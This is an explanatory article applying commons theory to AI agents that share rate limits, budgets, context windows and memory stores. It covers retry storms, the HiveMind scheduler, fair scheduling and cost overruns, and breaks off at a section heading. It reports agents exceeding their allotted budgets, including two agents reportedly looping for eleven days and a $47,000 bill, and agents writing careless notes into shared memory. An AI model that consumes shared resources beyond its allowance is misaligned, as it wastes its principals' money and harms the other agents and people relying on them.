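# Shared resources that AI agents can degrade: compute budgets, context windows, memory stores and human attention

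## What makes a resource shared by AI agents a commons

A commons is a resource that several parties use, and that each party's use depletes or degrades for the others. Pastures, fisheries and groundwater are the textbook examples. AI agents that work side by side also have commons. They send requests through one account, spend from one budget, write to one store of notes and pass their output to the same human reviewers. Each agent can do its own task sensibly while together they use up or spoil something they all need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisational boundaries, calls this "shared resource management failure". Its simplest case is a team of agents with a fixed pool of credits that resets every day.

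An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, where the model plans a step, acts through a tool, reads the result and plans again. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a web search or a program that edits files. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), an experiment with agents that share an energy reserve, defines an agent more generally as any computational process that receives observations and selects actions under a standing objective, and whose actions affect later states of the environment. That effect matters for shared resources because each agent must act in an environment that the others change. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for.

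Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier steps and fetched documents all take up room in it. Most agents reach their model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider's rate limit caps requests or tokens per minute, often for a whole account rather than for each agent that uses it. A shared memory is a lasting store of notes or facts that several agents read from and write to. A retrieval store is a searchable document collection from which software fetches passages for a model.

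*AgentRM* (2026), a resource manager for agent systems, treats sharing these resources as a problem that operating systems faced decades ago. An agent system has to divide rate limits, context windows and "execution lanes" (the slots in which tasks run) among competing tasks, much as an operating system divides processor time and memory among programs. The comparison is good for engineering, but it doesn't explain why users so often wreck a shared resource when nobody divides it. The older literature on pastures and fisheries is more help with that question.

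### Subtraction and exclusion

Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, in *The Drama of the Commons*, define a common-pool resource as one where each person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. If keeping people out is easy, the resource is a private good, like a fish on a market stall, which the seller can withhold from anyone who does not pay. A public good, such as knowledge of a physical law, is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others.

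An account with a rate limit of, say, 100 requests a minute passes the test of subtraction, because each request one agent sends leaves one fewer for the others that minute. Exclusion is a matter of degree, and Dietz and colleagues point out that it often depends on technology: keeping strangers' cattle off open rangeland was very expensive before barbed wire and feasible afterwards. For agents, the equivalent of the fence is software that can tell one agent's requests from another's and refuse some of them. If ten agents share a key without such software, any one of them can use the whole limit.

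The same source distinguishes the system that provides a resource from the units that people take out of it. The fishery is the system, or stock, and the fish landed this week are the flow. This distinction explains how the market in fish can work well while the fishery collapses. It can be hard to control who goes fishing but easy to control who gets the fish once they are caught. The fisher keeps the full price of the catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock.

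The distinction also shows how agents' shared resources differ. A spending budget is a stock that does not renew itself, so each withdrawal leaves less for later. A rate limit restricts flow, so an agent that uses up this minute's requests does not reduce the number available in the next. In a fishery, the flow depends on the stock, and fishing beyond a certain level reduces the catch because too few fish remain to replace those taken.

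### One request too many

Suppose ten agents share an account that is already near its limit. An extra request is worth 1 to the agent that sends it, because it advances that agent's task. It also causes delays and refusals that cost the group 1.5 in total, spread evenly over all ten, the sender included. Each agent therefore bears 0.15, and the sender comes out ahead:

1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

The other nine agents' choices do not alter this margin. Their requests make the sender worse off by the same amount whether or not it adds one of its own, so adding one is always the better choice for it by 0.85. If all ten reason alike, each gains 1 and bears ten shares of the cost:

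1 − (10 × 0.15) = −0.5.

Had all of them held back, each would stand at zero.

If k agents send requests, each sender ends with 1 − 0.15k and each agent that held back ends with −0.15k. The group loses 0.5 on every request, including the first. But senders still come out ahead up to k = 6, so a sender that judges the state of the account by its own results will see nothing wrong until a seventh agent joins. In general, suppose a request brings its sender a benefit b and does the group a total harm c, spread evenly over n agents. The sender gains whenever b exceeds c/n, while the group loses whenever c exceeds b. The trap exists when both are true, which means c is between b and nb. With a benefit of 1, that range is 1 to 10 for ten agents and 1 to 100 for a hundred.

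The arithmetic assumes that each request does the same harm to the other agents, which is a simplification. An extra request on an idle account does them no harm. Harm begins as use approaches capacity, so the arithmetic applies only to crowded accounts.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made essentially this argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He describes a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman receives all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1, but the effects of overgrazing fall on every herdsman, so his own share is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and then another, and so does everybody else, until the pasture is gone. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Read literally, his figures have the group breaking even on each animal. A total harm above 1, as in the example with ten agents,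 makes the group's loss explicit.

Hardin did not think appeals to responsibility could prevent this. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which could be mild or severe. The law forbids bank robbery outright, but a city can moderate shoppers' use of parking space with meters and fines, which make a long stay steadily more expensive. Hardin's main concern was human population growth, and he wanted coercion to replace each family's right to choose how many children to have. Dietz and colleagues report that he also thought conscience eliminates itself, because people who restrain their own use lose out to those who do not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* raises the same worry about agents, that one which restrains itself will lose out to counterparties that extract more.

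### Ostrom's reply

Hardin's argument is too general. He described a pasture that anyone may use without limit, which economists call open access, and assumed that all shared resources work this way. Researchers who had studied real pastures, forests and fisheries knew that many of them had rules about who could use what and when. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won a Nobel prize in economics for her work on these arrangements, spent much of her career studying why some of them last. In 1999, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues reviewed three decades of such research in *Revisiting the Commons* and concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable".

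Part of their evidence comes from a satellite image of the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia and China had imposed state-owned collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided pasture among individual households, while Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional group property and move between seasonal pastures. About three-quarters of the pasture in the Russian section had degraded, compared with more than a third in the Chinese section and a tenth in the Mongolian. The countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests that property rules have an effect but doesn't isolate it. For a closer test, Ostrom and colleagues cite a regression on irrigation systems in Nepal that controls for the size of a system, the slope of the land, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water. Government ownership and modern concrete headworks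 were both associated with less water reaching the far end of the canals. The farmers' own systems of mud, stone and trees did better because the farmers had working rules for sharing the water and the upkeep.

Successfully managed commons have rules that limit who may use the resource, how much and when. Somebody monitors compliance, and those who break the rules face sanctions. In the best-known version of Ostrom's findings, these sanctions are graduated, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated offences. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adopts these measures (monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions) as its starting point for agents.

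It is uncertain whether the list transfers to AI agents. Ostrom and colleagues tie success to conditions on the users as well as to rules. People do better when they depend on the resource for much of their living, share an understanding of how it works, can identify one another and have some initial trust that others will keep their promises. They also need some autonomy to make their own rules. Dietz and colleagues add that Hardin's prediction holds in experiments where people meet once and cannot communicate, though not necessarily in repeated games or where people can talk. An agent that starts each task afresh, cannot see the other agents on its account and cannot communicate with them is much closer to the people in those one-off experiments than to Nepalese villagers. This is an inference from research on people, and experiments on language models are needed to show how they behave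 in that position.

Rules for using a shared resource benefit every user, including those who did not help write or enforce them. Dietz and colleagues therefore count the rules themselves as a public good, which each user is tempted to let someone else provide. For example, ten agents with ten separate tasks have no reason, within those tasks, to stop and build a queue for the resource they share.

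### The dilemma among artificial agents

Concern about how programs share a machine is older than language models. In *Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller (1988) asked how prices could govern pieces of software's use of processor capacity and data storage, so that local decisions would determine allocation instead of a central plan. Turner (1993) explicitly applied Hardin's argument to distributed AI, now called multi-agent systems, in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*. He argued that a shared resource is doomed when rational agents use it near its capacity, and that agents in a distributed AI system would meet the same fate as Hardin's herdsmen. He discussed three kinds of solution, namely conventions that agents follow, privatisation of the resource, and Hardin's mutual coercion. The qualification "near its capacity" is important for the reason already given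 about the idle account.

A company that gives all its agents the same goal can still face a tragedy of the commons, even though the agents have no conflict of interest. In *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, Hogg (1995) studied large distributed systems in which autonomous agents choose at different times, each using local information that may be uncertain or out of date. He found that these systems can face social dilemmas even when their designers had a single overall goal in mind, because limited information can produce such dilemmas just as conflicting incentives can.

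Suppose ten agents with the same goal share an account, and each checks a usage figure that is half a minute old. The figure shows room for five more requests. Each agent has a useful request to make and cannot find out what the others are about to do, so all ten send their requests and five fail. This happens even though no agent puts its own interest first. To avoid it, each agent would need to know the current state of the account and how its own request ranked against the other nine.

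Strictly, the problems Hogg names are public-goods problems, in which a good is available to everyone regardless of who contributed to it and need not run out. But the same mechanism applies to a commons, because an agent that cannot see how its request harms the others will act as if it did no harm. A shared goal therefore removes conflicting goals as a cause of overuse, but agents may still overuse the resource because they cannot see that harm.

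### Exhaustion, congestion and pollution

Users can degrade a shared resource by taking too much from it, which is overuse, or by putting the wrong things in. Overuse has two forms that call for different responses.

Exhaustion is the loss of a stock. A budget that agents have spent is gone until someone tops it up, and a reserve that they have drawn down too far may recover slowly or not at all. Congestion is a temporary shortage. Dietz and colleagues give the example of radio bandwidth. Too many broadcasters at once interfere with each other, but the band is fully usable again as soon as some of them stop. Overuse leaves less for others at the time but cannot permanently destroy the resource. An account-wide rate limit works the same way. Congestion causes lost work and wasted attempts. A rule that spaces out requests can cure it, but would not refill an empty budget.

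People can also degrade a commons by putting something harmful into it, as they do when they pollute. Hardin described pollution as the tragedy in reverse. The factory owner's share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it, so he discharges it. Hardin thought pollution was the harder problem because people can fence a pasture but not the air or a flowing river. Dietz and colleagues call a resource into which people put unwanted by-products a "sink", and note that research on sinks is less developed than research on extraction. For agents, the sinks are stores of text. An agent that saves a careless note to a shared memory has finished its own task, and the harm falls on whichever agents later read the note and rely on it. Somebody then has to notice the note and make the effort to delete it.

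Agents can both deplete and pollute some of the resources they share, as people do with many rivers. A context window has a fixed number of tokens, so material for one purpose leaves less room for material for another. According to *AgentRM*, when the window overfills, current systems either cut off recent history, losing important context, or crash. Irrelevant text can also make the window less useful well before it is full.

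| Resource | Unit | Capacity | Renewal | Who could exclude users | How it degrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit on one account | Request or token | Provider's cap per minute | Every minute | Provider; holder of the account | Congestion |
| Spending budget | Dollar or credit | Sum allotted | None until someone tops it up or resets it | Organisation that pays | Exhaustion |
| Renewable reserve | Unit of energy, water or similar | Size of the reserve | Gradual, under moderate use | Operator of the reserve | Exhaustion |
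| Fixed capacity, such as a transmission line | Share of the load | Sustainable load | At once, when use falls | Operator | Congestion |
| Public website or tool registry | Page served; entry listed | Server capacity; users' ability to sort entries | At once for traffic; by clean-up for entries | Operator, at some cost | Congestion; pollution |
| Context window | Token | Model's maximum | When software clears or shortens the contents | Developer who decides what goes in | Exhaustion; pollution |
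| Shared memory | Entry | Storage, and what a reader can use of it | By correction or deletion | Operator who grants permission to write | Pollution |
| Retrieval store | Document; place in the search results | Number of passages fetched per query | By removal of bad documents | Curator of the collection | Pollution |
| Human attention | Minute of review | Reviewers' working hours | Daily, within limits | Reviewers or their project | Congestion; exhaustion |

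Dietz and colleagues add that a resource is harder to manage when it is hard to measure. Farmers can see how much water a dam holds, but wild animals move about and are hard to count. Budgets and rate limits are easy to measure because the provider meters every token. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the share of false notes in a memory or the patience of a reviewer.

### Resources that have an owner

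These resources may not be commons at all, because almost all of them belong to somebody who could ration them. For example, a provider can cut off an account, and a company can give each of its agents a separate allowance.

The usual answer is that the objection rests on a confusion between a resource and the rules for its use. Ostrom and colleagues apply the term common-pool resource "regardless of the property rights involved", and list four regimes for holding such resources: open access, group property, individual property and government property. A pasture still has room for only so many cattle after its ownership changes.

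This answer is correct, but it addresses only half of the objection. Ownership doesn't matter under Ostrom's definition, but excluding users must be especially difficult. A company can easily exclude users from its own API key, so on a strict reading the key is private property that its owner has chosen to share with ten users at once. Counting it as a commons requires a slightly wider definition that includes resources from which users are not excluded, even if excluding them would be easy.

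One good reason to accept the wider definition is that users' incentives depend on the rules in force, not on rights the owner never exercises. Dietz and colleagues describe what happened when governments in many developing countries took over forests and pastures that villages had managed. The governments often lacked the staff to monitor the land, and the old local rules no longer had legal standing. In practice, access became open and people raced to use the resource. A company that issues one key to a group of agents without setting a limit for each is in a similar position, though it can fix the problem much more easily.

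A cap on total use does not stop users from competing for their part of it. In the North Pacific halibut fishery, catch limits protected the fish for decades, but nobody had a share of the permitted catch, so boats raced to take as much as possible before the others did. The race caused economic waste, endangered crews and lowered the quality of the fish. A provider's rate limit resembles a total catch limit in that it protects the provider's servers but leaves the agents behind the account to race for what it allows. To end the race, the account owner has to decide how much each agent should get. This is harder than shutting agents out because the owner has to know whose request matters most.

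The objection is partly right, because an owner with full control of the account can impose quotas quickly without winning anyone's trust. Much of what Ostrom learned about how users reach agreement among themselves therefore matters less within a single organisation than where agents of different principals share a resource and no one party can set the rules for all.

### Text that reading does not use up

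The other objection concerns stores of text, since a thousand agents can read a document without changing it. Knowledge is a standard example of a public good for this reason. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, nevertheless considered what research on common-pool resources could offer the study of scholarly information. Ostrom and colleagues had earlier listed the World Wide Web among common-pool resources, alongside irrigation systems.

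Subtraction does occur in the limited resources used to deliver and read text. A server can answer only so many requests at a time. A document in a context window leaves less room for others, and when a search returns only ten passages, a worthless one takes the place of another. Ostrom and colleagues note that use of a common-pool resource can reduce either its quantity or its quality. If agents add a hundred false entries to a memory of a hundred true ones, every true entry is still there, but a reader who picks an entry at random will get a false one half the time.

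Dietz and colleagues observe that a forest provides both timber, where one person's use leaves less for others, and flood protection, where it does not, and that cutting the timber can reduce the protection. Similarly, any number of agents may use the knowledge in a document collection, but the collection can absorb only a limited amount of bad material before searches stop finding the good material. The objection therefore holds for a collection that agents can only read, on servers with spare capacity, but fails once agents can also write to it.

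## Eleven coding agents on one API key

On 15 April 2026, a group of researchers started eleven copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write scripts that demonstrate security flaws. All eleven used the same API key and reached Anthropic through the same network proxy, a program that relays traffic between other programs. Eight agents finished. Two failed when their connections broke off, and one failed with an HTTP 502, the error a proxy returns when it gets no valid answer from the server behind it. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the three had used about 45,000 tokens, so the failures wasted about 135,000 tokens and 15 minutes. The researchers judged that the API had enough capacity to serve all eleven agents one after another, and concluded that the agents had lacked coordination.

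The lost tokens cost about $2 at the $15 per million input tokens they quote for Anthropic's Opus model. Losing three half-finished jobs probably mattered more.

The shared key may not have been the resource that ran out. Anthropic's API answers a request over the rate limit with error 429, and none of the three agents is reported to have failed with a 429. A broken connection or a 502 could just as well have come from the proxy, which all eleven agents also shared. In that case, the agents would still have overloaded a shared resource, but raising the key's rate limit would not have helped.

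### Why one failed call can end a session

Each call a coding agent makes depends on the answer to the one before. According to Agyemang and colleagues, a coding session can use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls. If the agent stops on an error, its edits remain in the files but the context that explains them is lost, so a replacement agent has to start again in a half-changed project.

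Even rare errors add up over a long session. If each call fails with probability p, and any failure ends the session, the chance of getting through n calls is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% failure rate and 50 calls, the chance is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so roughly four sessions in ten fail. Allowing one retry per call cuts the effective failure rate to 0.01% and the share of failed sessions to about 0.5%. This assumes that the second attempt fails independently of the first, which is reasonable for a random network fault but not for an overloaded account, because the account is still overloaded when the call is retried a moment later.

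Claude Code retries a request up to ten times after a temporary failure, with growing waits between attempts, according to Anthropic's error reference. If the failure comes after the model has completed some text or a tool call, Claude Code keeps the finished part and continues from there, because resending the request could run the same tool calls twice. Before version 2.1.199, it discarded the partial answer and reported the whole turn as an error if the server failed midway. If the eleven agents ran a version that old, a single server error partway through a response could have ended an agent's turn. In an interactive session, a person can then type "try again", but there may be nobody watching all eleven agents at once.

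### One limit for the whole account

*Rate limits*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model. The caps apply to the whole organisation, and Anthropic does not guarantee that an organisation can always reach them. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists sharing a key with other users or applications among the causes of a 429 error.

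The limiter works as a "token bucket", in which the tokens are permits rather than pieces of text. Permits flow into the bucket at a steady rate up to a maximum, and each request takes some out. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one per second, so the burst from starting many agents at once can lead to refusals even when the minute's total is well under the cap. Anthropic also has "ramp limits" on how quickly an organisation's token usage can grow, and a burst within a few seconds can exceed them too.

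Agents can reach the token limit before the request limit. Anthropic's lowest published standard limits allow 1,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5, though new accounts may start lower. If eleven agents each make a call every ten seconds and send 40,000 tokens of history with each, they make only 66 requests a minute but send 2.64 million tokens, which is over the limit. Most of this history is the same from one call to the next, and Anthropic does not count tokens that it can read from a cache of recent text. If the agents' software is set up so that 80% of the tokens come from the cache, only 528,000 count, which is well within the limit.

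A 429 can also mean that the organisation has reached its monthly spending cap, in which case retrying is useless until access resumes.

### How a retry storm builds

Most software responds to a 429 with exponential backoff, which means waiting briefly, trying again, and doubling the wait after each refusal. This works well for a single client, but when many clients share a limit, their retries alone can exceed it.

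Suppose an account gains one permit a second and can hold up to five. Eleven agents send a request at the same moment, and each refused agent waits 2 seconds before retrying, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 if it keeps being refused. OpenAI's *Rate limits* warns that unsuccessful requests count towards the per-minute limit. A simple model of this lets a refused request use up a permit too, so the balance can fall below zero.

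| Time | Permits available | Requests | Admitted | Refused | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 | 11 | 5 | 6 | −6 |
| 2 s | −4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −10 |
| 6 s | −6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −12 |
| 14 s | −4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −10 |
| 30 s | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 62 s | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The agents needed 36 attempts and 62 seconds to get eleven requests through. If the six refused agents had instead queued and sent one request a second, all eleven requests would have gone through in 6 seconds with no refusals. With a limiter that does not count refused requests against the limit, the same backoff also finishes in 6 seconds but takes 21 attempts. The five agents that got through at the start would soon make their next calls, which the example leaves out.

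OpenAI advises adding a small random delay so that clients do not all retry at once. It also warns about nested retry loops. If a program makes up to four attempts at a task, and the library it calls makes up to four attempts each time, one request can become sixteen. *Rate Limit Hierarchy Collapse*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co that offers no data, describes a loop peculiar to agents, in which a model may treat its tools as broken after three refused calls and try others, which sends still more requests.

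Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025), in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, measured how much independent backoff wastes by running up to 100 simulated clients against a real rate limiter that could admit 500 requests in five minutes. They compared backoff with adaptive clients, which raise their own sending rate after a success and halve it after a refusal. With 100 clients and 800 requests, the adaptive clients received 90.5% fewer 429 errors than clients using backoff but took 23.1% longer to finish everything. A second adaptive version, which also received periodic reports on the other clients' traffic, had 91.7% fewer errors than backoff and took only 11.7% longer. Simple backoff finished fastest, so whether it is wasteful depends on how much harm a refusal does, which is a lot for an agent that fails after a few refusals.

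### A scheduler between the agents and the provider

Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind, a proxy that runs on the same machine as the agents and schedules their API requests. The only change the agents need is a new address for those requests.

Its admission control holds back new requests when the number in progress reaches a limit. Its rate-limit tracking reads the remaining allowance that providers report with each answer, and pauses agents when little is left. For providers that don't report an allowance, it counts the requests and tokens used over the past minute.

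The admission limit changes with conditions, by a rule that comes from internet congestion control. Let c be the number of requests allowed at once. At each update:

- if the average response time is at or below a target, c becomes c + 0.5, up to a maximum;
- if the average is above the target, or a request meets a 429, a 502 or a broken connection, c becomes c × 0.5, down to a minimum.

HiveMind's default settings for Anthropic are a maximum of 5 and a target of 3,000 milliseconds. Starting from c = 4, an average of 2,100 milliseconds raises the limit to 4.5, and a second good average of 2,700 raises it to 5. A 502 error then halves it to 2.5, and it takes five good updates to get back to 5. Engineers call this "additive increase, multiplicative decrease". The true capacity is unknown, so the sender raises its limit in small steps and cuts it sharply after an overload, because overload causes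 more overload.

A circuit breaker handles more serious failures. If at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, HiveMind stops forwarding requests and immediately returns an error with a suggested wait time. After ten seconds it lets one request through as a test, and it resumes normal service if that request succeeds. This gives the provider time to recover, but an agent that doesn't retry on its own would stop when it received the error.

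Each agent also has a token limit. HiveMind warns the agent when it reaches 85% of the limit, then saves its state and stops it at 100%. A priority queue sorts waiting tasks by four levels of importance, then by estimated token use, lowest first, and then by age. The queue holds back any task that depends on an unfinished one.

Finally, HiveMind retries temporary failures itself. Before each retry it waits for a delay that doubles with each attempt, plus a random extra of up to the initial delay. If the initial delay is one second, the first three waits are 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5 seconds. If the provider specifies a wait, HiveMind uses that instead. Retries pass through the same admission gate as other requests, so they cannot all arrive together, and the agent notices only a slow answer. Retrying is not always safe if the connection breaks during a streamed answer, because HiveMind passes the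 answer on as it arrives and the agent may already have acted on the first part.

Farkiani and colleagues point out that a central proxy becomes a bottleneck that itself needs protection from overload. The April agents may have run into this problem. HiveMind also runs on a single machine so far, and Agyemang and colleagues have not yet evaluated it with agents on several machines that share a key.

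### What the simulations support

The main evaluation used a mock server, a program that imitates a provider's limits and errors. Agyemang and colleagues ran simulated agents against it in seven scenarios, with and without HiveMind.

| Scenario | Agents | Requests per minute | Injected errors | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-5 | 5 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
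| Micro-10 | 10 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Micro-20 | 20 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Micro-50 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Replay-11 | 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| Stress | 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| Latency spikes | 10 | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The gap between the last two columns is very large, but the agents without HiveMind were unusually fragile. All ten failed in Micro-10 even though the server injected no errors, which suggests that a single refusal was enough to make an agent fail. Claude Code, which retries ten times, would be much less fragile. The table therefore mostly compares coordinated retries with no retries. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying on their own would cause a retry storm, but they did not include such agents in the comparison.

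The researchers also ran the eleven-agent scenario with parts of the system switched off. Without retries, 7 of the 11 agents died. With admission control alone, 9 died. One died when only the adaptive limit was removed, and none died when only admission control or only rate-limit tracking was removed. They had expected admission control to be enough by itself, but concluded that retry is the most important part.

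That conclusion is sound for this scenario but depends heavily on how the scenario was designed. The mock server failed 13% of requests at random, regardless of how the agents behaved. Over ten calls, an agent has a 75% chance of getting at least one such error, and queueing cannot prevent it. A test without injected errors would have shown how admission control and rate-limit tracking perform against contention alone.

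The results for the full system also disagree. In the main comparison it lost 2 agents (18%) in the eleven-agent scenario. In the test with parts switched off it lost none, and HiveMind's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, also gives 0%. The difference could be chance, since Agyemang and colleagues report one figure per scenario and no spread over repeated runs. But if two runs of the same system can differ by two agents, the single death without the adaptive limit is no evidence that the limit helps. The seven deaths without retries are well outside that range. Agyemang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures in Replay-11 and Stress to the injected errors, which leaves the 10% failure rates in Micro-10 and Micro-20 unexplained.

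HiveMind has also run with real models, but only small ones on local servers. Ten agents made three calls each, and all succeeded with or without the proxy. The servers queued waiting requests instead of refusing them, so there was no storm to prevent. The proxy added less than 3 milliseconds per request. Agyemang and colleagues acknowledge that a real test needs a cloud provider with hard limits.

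They also claim that all eleven agents in April would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart. Nobody tested this, and I see little reason to believe it. The last agent would have started 50 seconds after the first, while the three failures alone wasted about 15 minutes. The sessions would have overlapped for most of their length, and nothing would have kept their later calls apart.

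### Congestion on real hardware

Better evidence for the adaptive rule comes from a related problem. In *CONCUR*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied large batches of agents on graphics processors that the researchers controlled. The scarce resource was the memory where a server stores its work on text it has already processed. When an agent pauses to use a tool, the server may discard that agent's stored work to make room for others, and then has to recompute it when the agent resumes. As the agents' histories grow, the server spends more time recomputing, which took 49.1% of the total time in one run. Once recomputing takes up enough of the server's time, adding agents reduces the total work the group gets done.

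The remedy limits how many agents are active. It adds two agents at a time while less than 20% of the memory is in use. It halves the number of agents when more than 50% is in use and less than 20% of the earlier work the server needs is still stored there. With a batch of 256 on eight processors, the run took 1,480 seconds without control and 362 seconds with this limit. A fixed cap on the number of requests took 2,049 seconds, longer than no control, because it held up agents until the server had discarded their text. The same kind of cap halved the time on four processors, so a fixed cap that speeds up one system can slow down another.

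The adaptive rule also needs tuning. When Chen and colleagues lowered the memory threshold for admitting more agents from 20% to 10%, the time rose from 362 seconds to 2,894. Their system can read the server's memory use directly. HiveMind's task is harder because a customer of a commercial API can see response times, refusals and the remaining allowance, but not the load on the provider's servers.

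### Who waits

A queue that keeps every agent running still needs a rule for whose request goes next. Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De studied this in a Stanford course project, *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, and also ran the comparison with independent backoff that the HiveMind paper lacks. They sent 30 sessions through one proxy to a real OpenAI model, under artificially low rate limits. Each session made eleven calls: a plan, five analyses in parallel, a draft, three reviews in parallel and a final version. A session could not move on from a parallel stage until the slowest call in that stage had finished.

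They compared backoff with a simple queue, which serves requests in order of arrival, and with a priority rule. Under the priority rule, a session with n unfinished calls gets priority 1/n. Five analyses start at 0.2 each, and the last unfinished one rises to 1 because it alone is holding up the session. The table gives the average session time in seconds, then the time within which 95% of sessions finished.

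| Scarce resource and arrivals | Backoff | Simple queue | Priority 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, steady | 745 / 877 | 729 / 831 | 479 / 828 |
| Requests, bursts | 601 / 888 | 648 / 800 | 421 / 710 |
| Tokens, steady | 897 / 1,097 | 826 / 1,114 | 647 / 1,085 |
| Tokens, bursts | 870 / 1,125 | 720 / 954 | 594 / 1,000 |

A simple queue reduces refused attempts but does not necessarily finish work sooner. When requests were scarce, backoff produced 1,798 refused attempts, compared with about 300 for the queues. Yet backoff was only slightly slower than the simple queue when arrivals were steady, and it was faster on average when they came in bursts.

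The priority rule gains so much because it changes the order of the work. Suppose two sessions need five calls each and the limit admits one call a second. If they take turns, they finish after 9 and 10 seconds, an average of 9.5. If one session makes all its calls first, they finish after 5 and 10 seconds, an average of 7.5. Reordering helps only when there is a queue. At OpenAI's ordinary limits with 200 sessions, the priority rule was 15% faster on average than the simple queue when sessions arrived in bursts, but about 5% slower when they arrived steadily a quarter of a second apart.

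A lower average can also hide longer waits for some sessions. When tokens were scarce and sessions came in bursts, the priority rule cut the average by 17.6% but moved the 95% mark from 954 seconds under the simple queue to 1,000. That difference is small and comes from single runs, but it could grow much larger because the rule favors sessions with fewer outstanding calls. If sessions with one outstanding call keep arriving, each gets priority 1, and a session with five calls, which gets priority 0.2, may wait indefinitely. HiveMind's preference for small tasks has the same weakness. The usual safeguard is to raise a task's priority as it waits, so that it eventually runs.

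Sharing the limit fairly also requires choosing whether to count requests or tokens. If every agent gets the same number of requests, one that sends 12,000 tokens at a time uses sixty times as much of the token limit as one that sends 200. Equal token shares avoid this, but agents with long tasks then progress more slowly. Either way, equal shares waste capacity when some agents need less than theirs. Max-min fairness, a standard solution, gives the unused capacity to agents that need more. If three agents need 10, 20 and 60 requests a minute from a limit of 60, each starts with a share of 20. The first needs only 10, so the third gets the spare 10, for a total of 30.

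Equal treatment may be the wrong goal. tianpan.co's *The Noisy Neighbor Is You*, another practitioner's post without data, describes a bulk job that summarises old documents and uses up the allowance it shares with a chatbot while customers wait. The provider cannot tell which requests matter more, and a shared limit guarantees the chatbot no minimum, but the account's owner can set one. Anthropic lets an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limit one workspace, a subdivision of the account, to 30,000. This keeps at least 10,000 for the other workspaces, plus whatever the restricted one leaves unused. Unless the others have limits too, they can still use all 40,000 and leave the restricted workspace with nothing.

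## A spending budget divided among agents that delegate work

When one agent spends money from a shared budget, the others can't use it until somebody adds more or the budget resets. A rate limit refills by the minute, but a budget may take a day to reset if the operator issues credits daily, or most of a year if the budget is annual. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months.

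*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a research system of four agents that had no budget. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification in a loop. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

The evidence for this story is weak. Ye and Tan cite a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups, and Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to an earlier post on Medium. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the account given by GetOnStack, the company that ran the agents, and warns that this account also promotes a product GetOnStack was building to prevent such failures. The weekly costs in that summary are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 and leave $21,342 of the reported $47,000 unexplained.

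Smaller losses are much better documented. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, each backed by a quoted GitHub report. The largest loss was about $2,150, so the $47,000 bill would be roughly 22 times as large. In another case, a fault in Claude Code cost one user $235 in four days. Because Khan searched for such failures, the collection shows that they recur across many projects but not how common they are.

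### Why loops and delegation cost so much

A loop's cost can grow much faster than its length. As the Stevens Institute of Technology explains, providers charge for all the input on every turn, including the history that the agent has already sent. If each turn adds a tokens to the history, n turns send a total of

a × n(n + 1)/2.

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the agent resends the full history every time, ten turns send 55,000 tokens and a hundred turns send 5.05 million, about 92 times as many. The total grows more slowly once the history fills the context window, and caching makes repeated text cheaper.

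The most familiar figure for token use in multi-agent systems comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2025 that its research system used about 15 times as many tokens as a single chat. *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) repeats the figure and attributes much of the extra use to duplication between agents. Some of the increase would occur without delegation, because a single agent also uses more tokens than a chat. A multi-agent system must therefore use less than 15 times as many tokens as a single agent doing the same work.

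Splitting a task can save tokens. By the formula above, one agent that takes 50 steps sends 1.275 million tokens. Five agents that take ten steps each send 275,000 in total, because none carries the others' history. Delegation uses more tokens when the agents repeat each other's work, need long instructions or take more steps overall, and the delegating agent may not see this happening.

### Two agents and one remaining dollar

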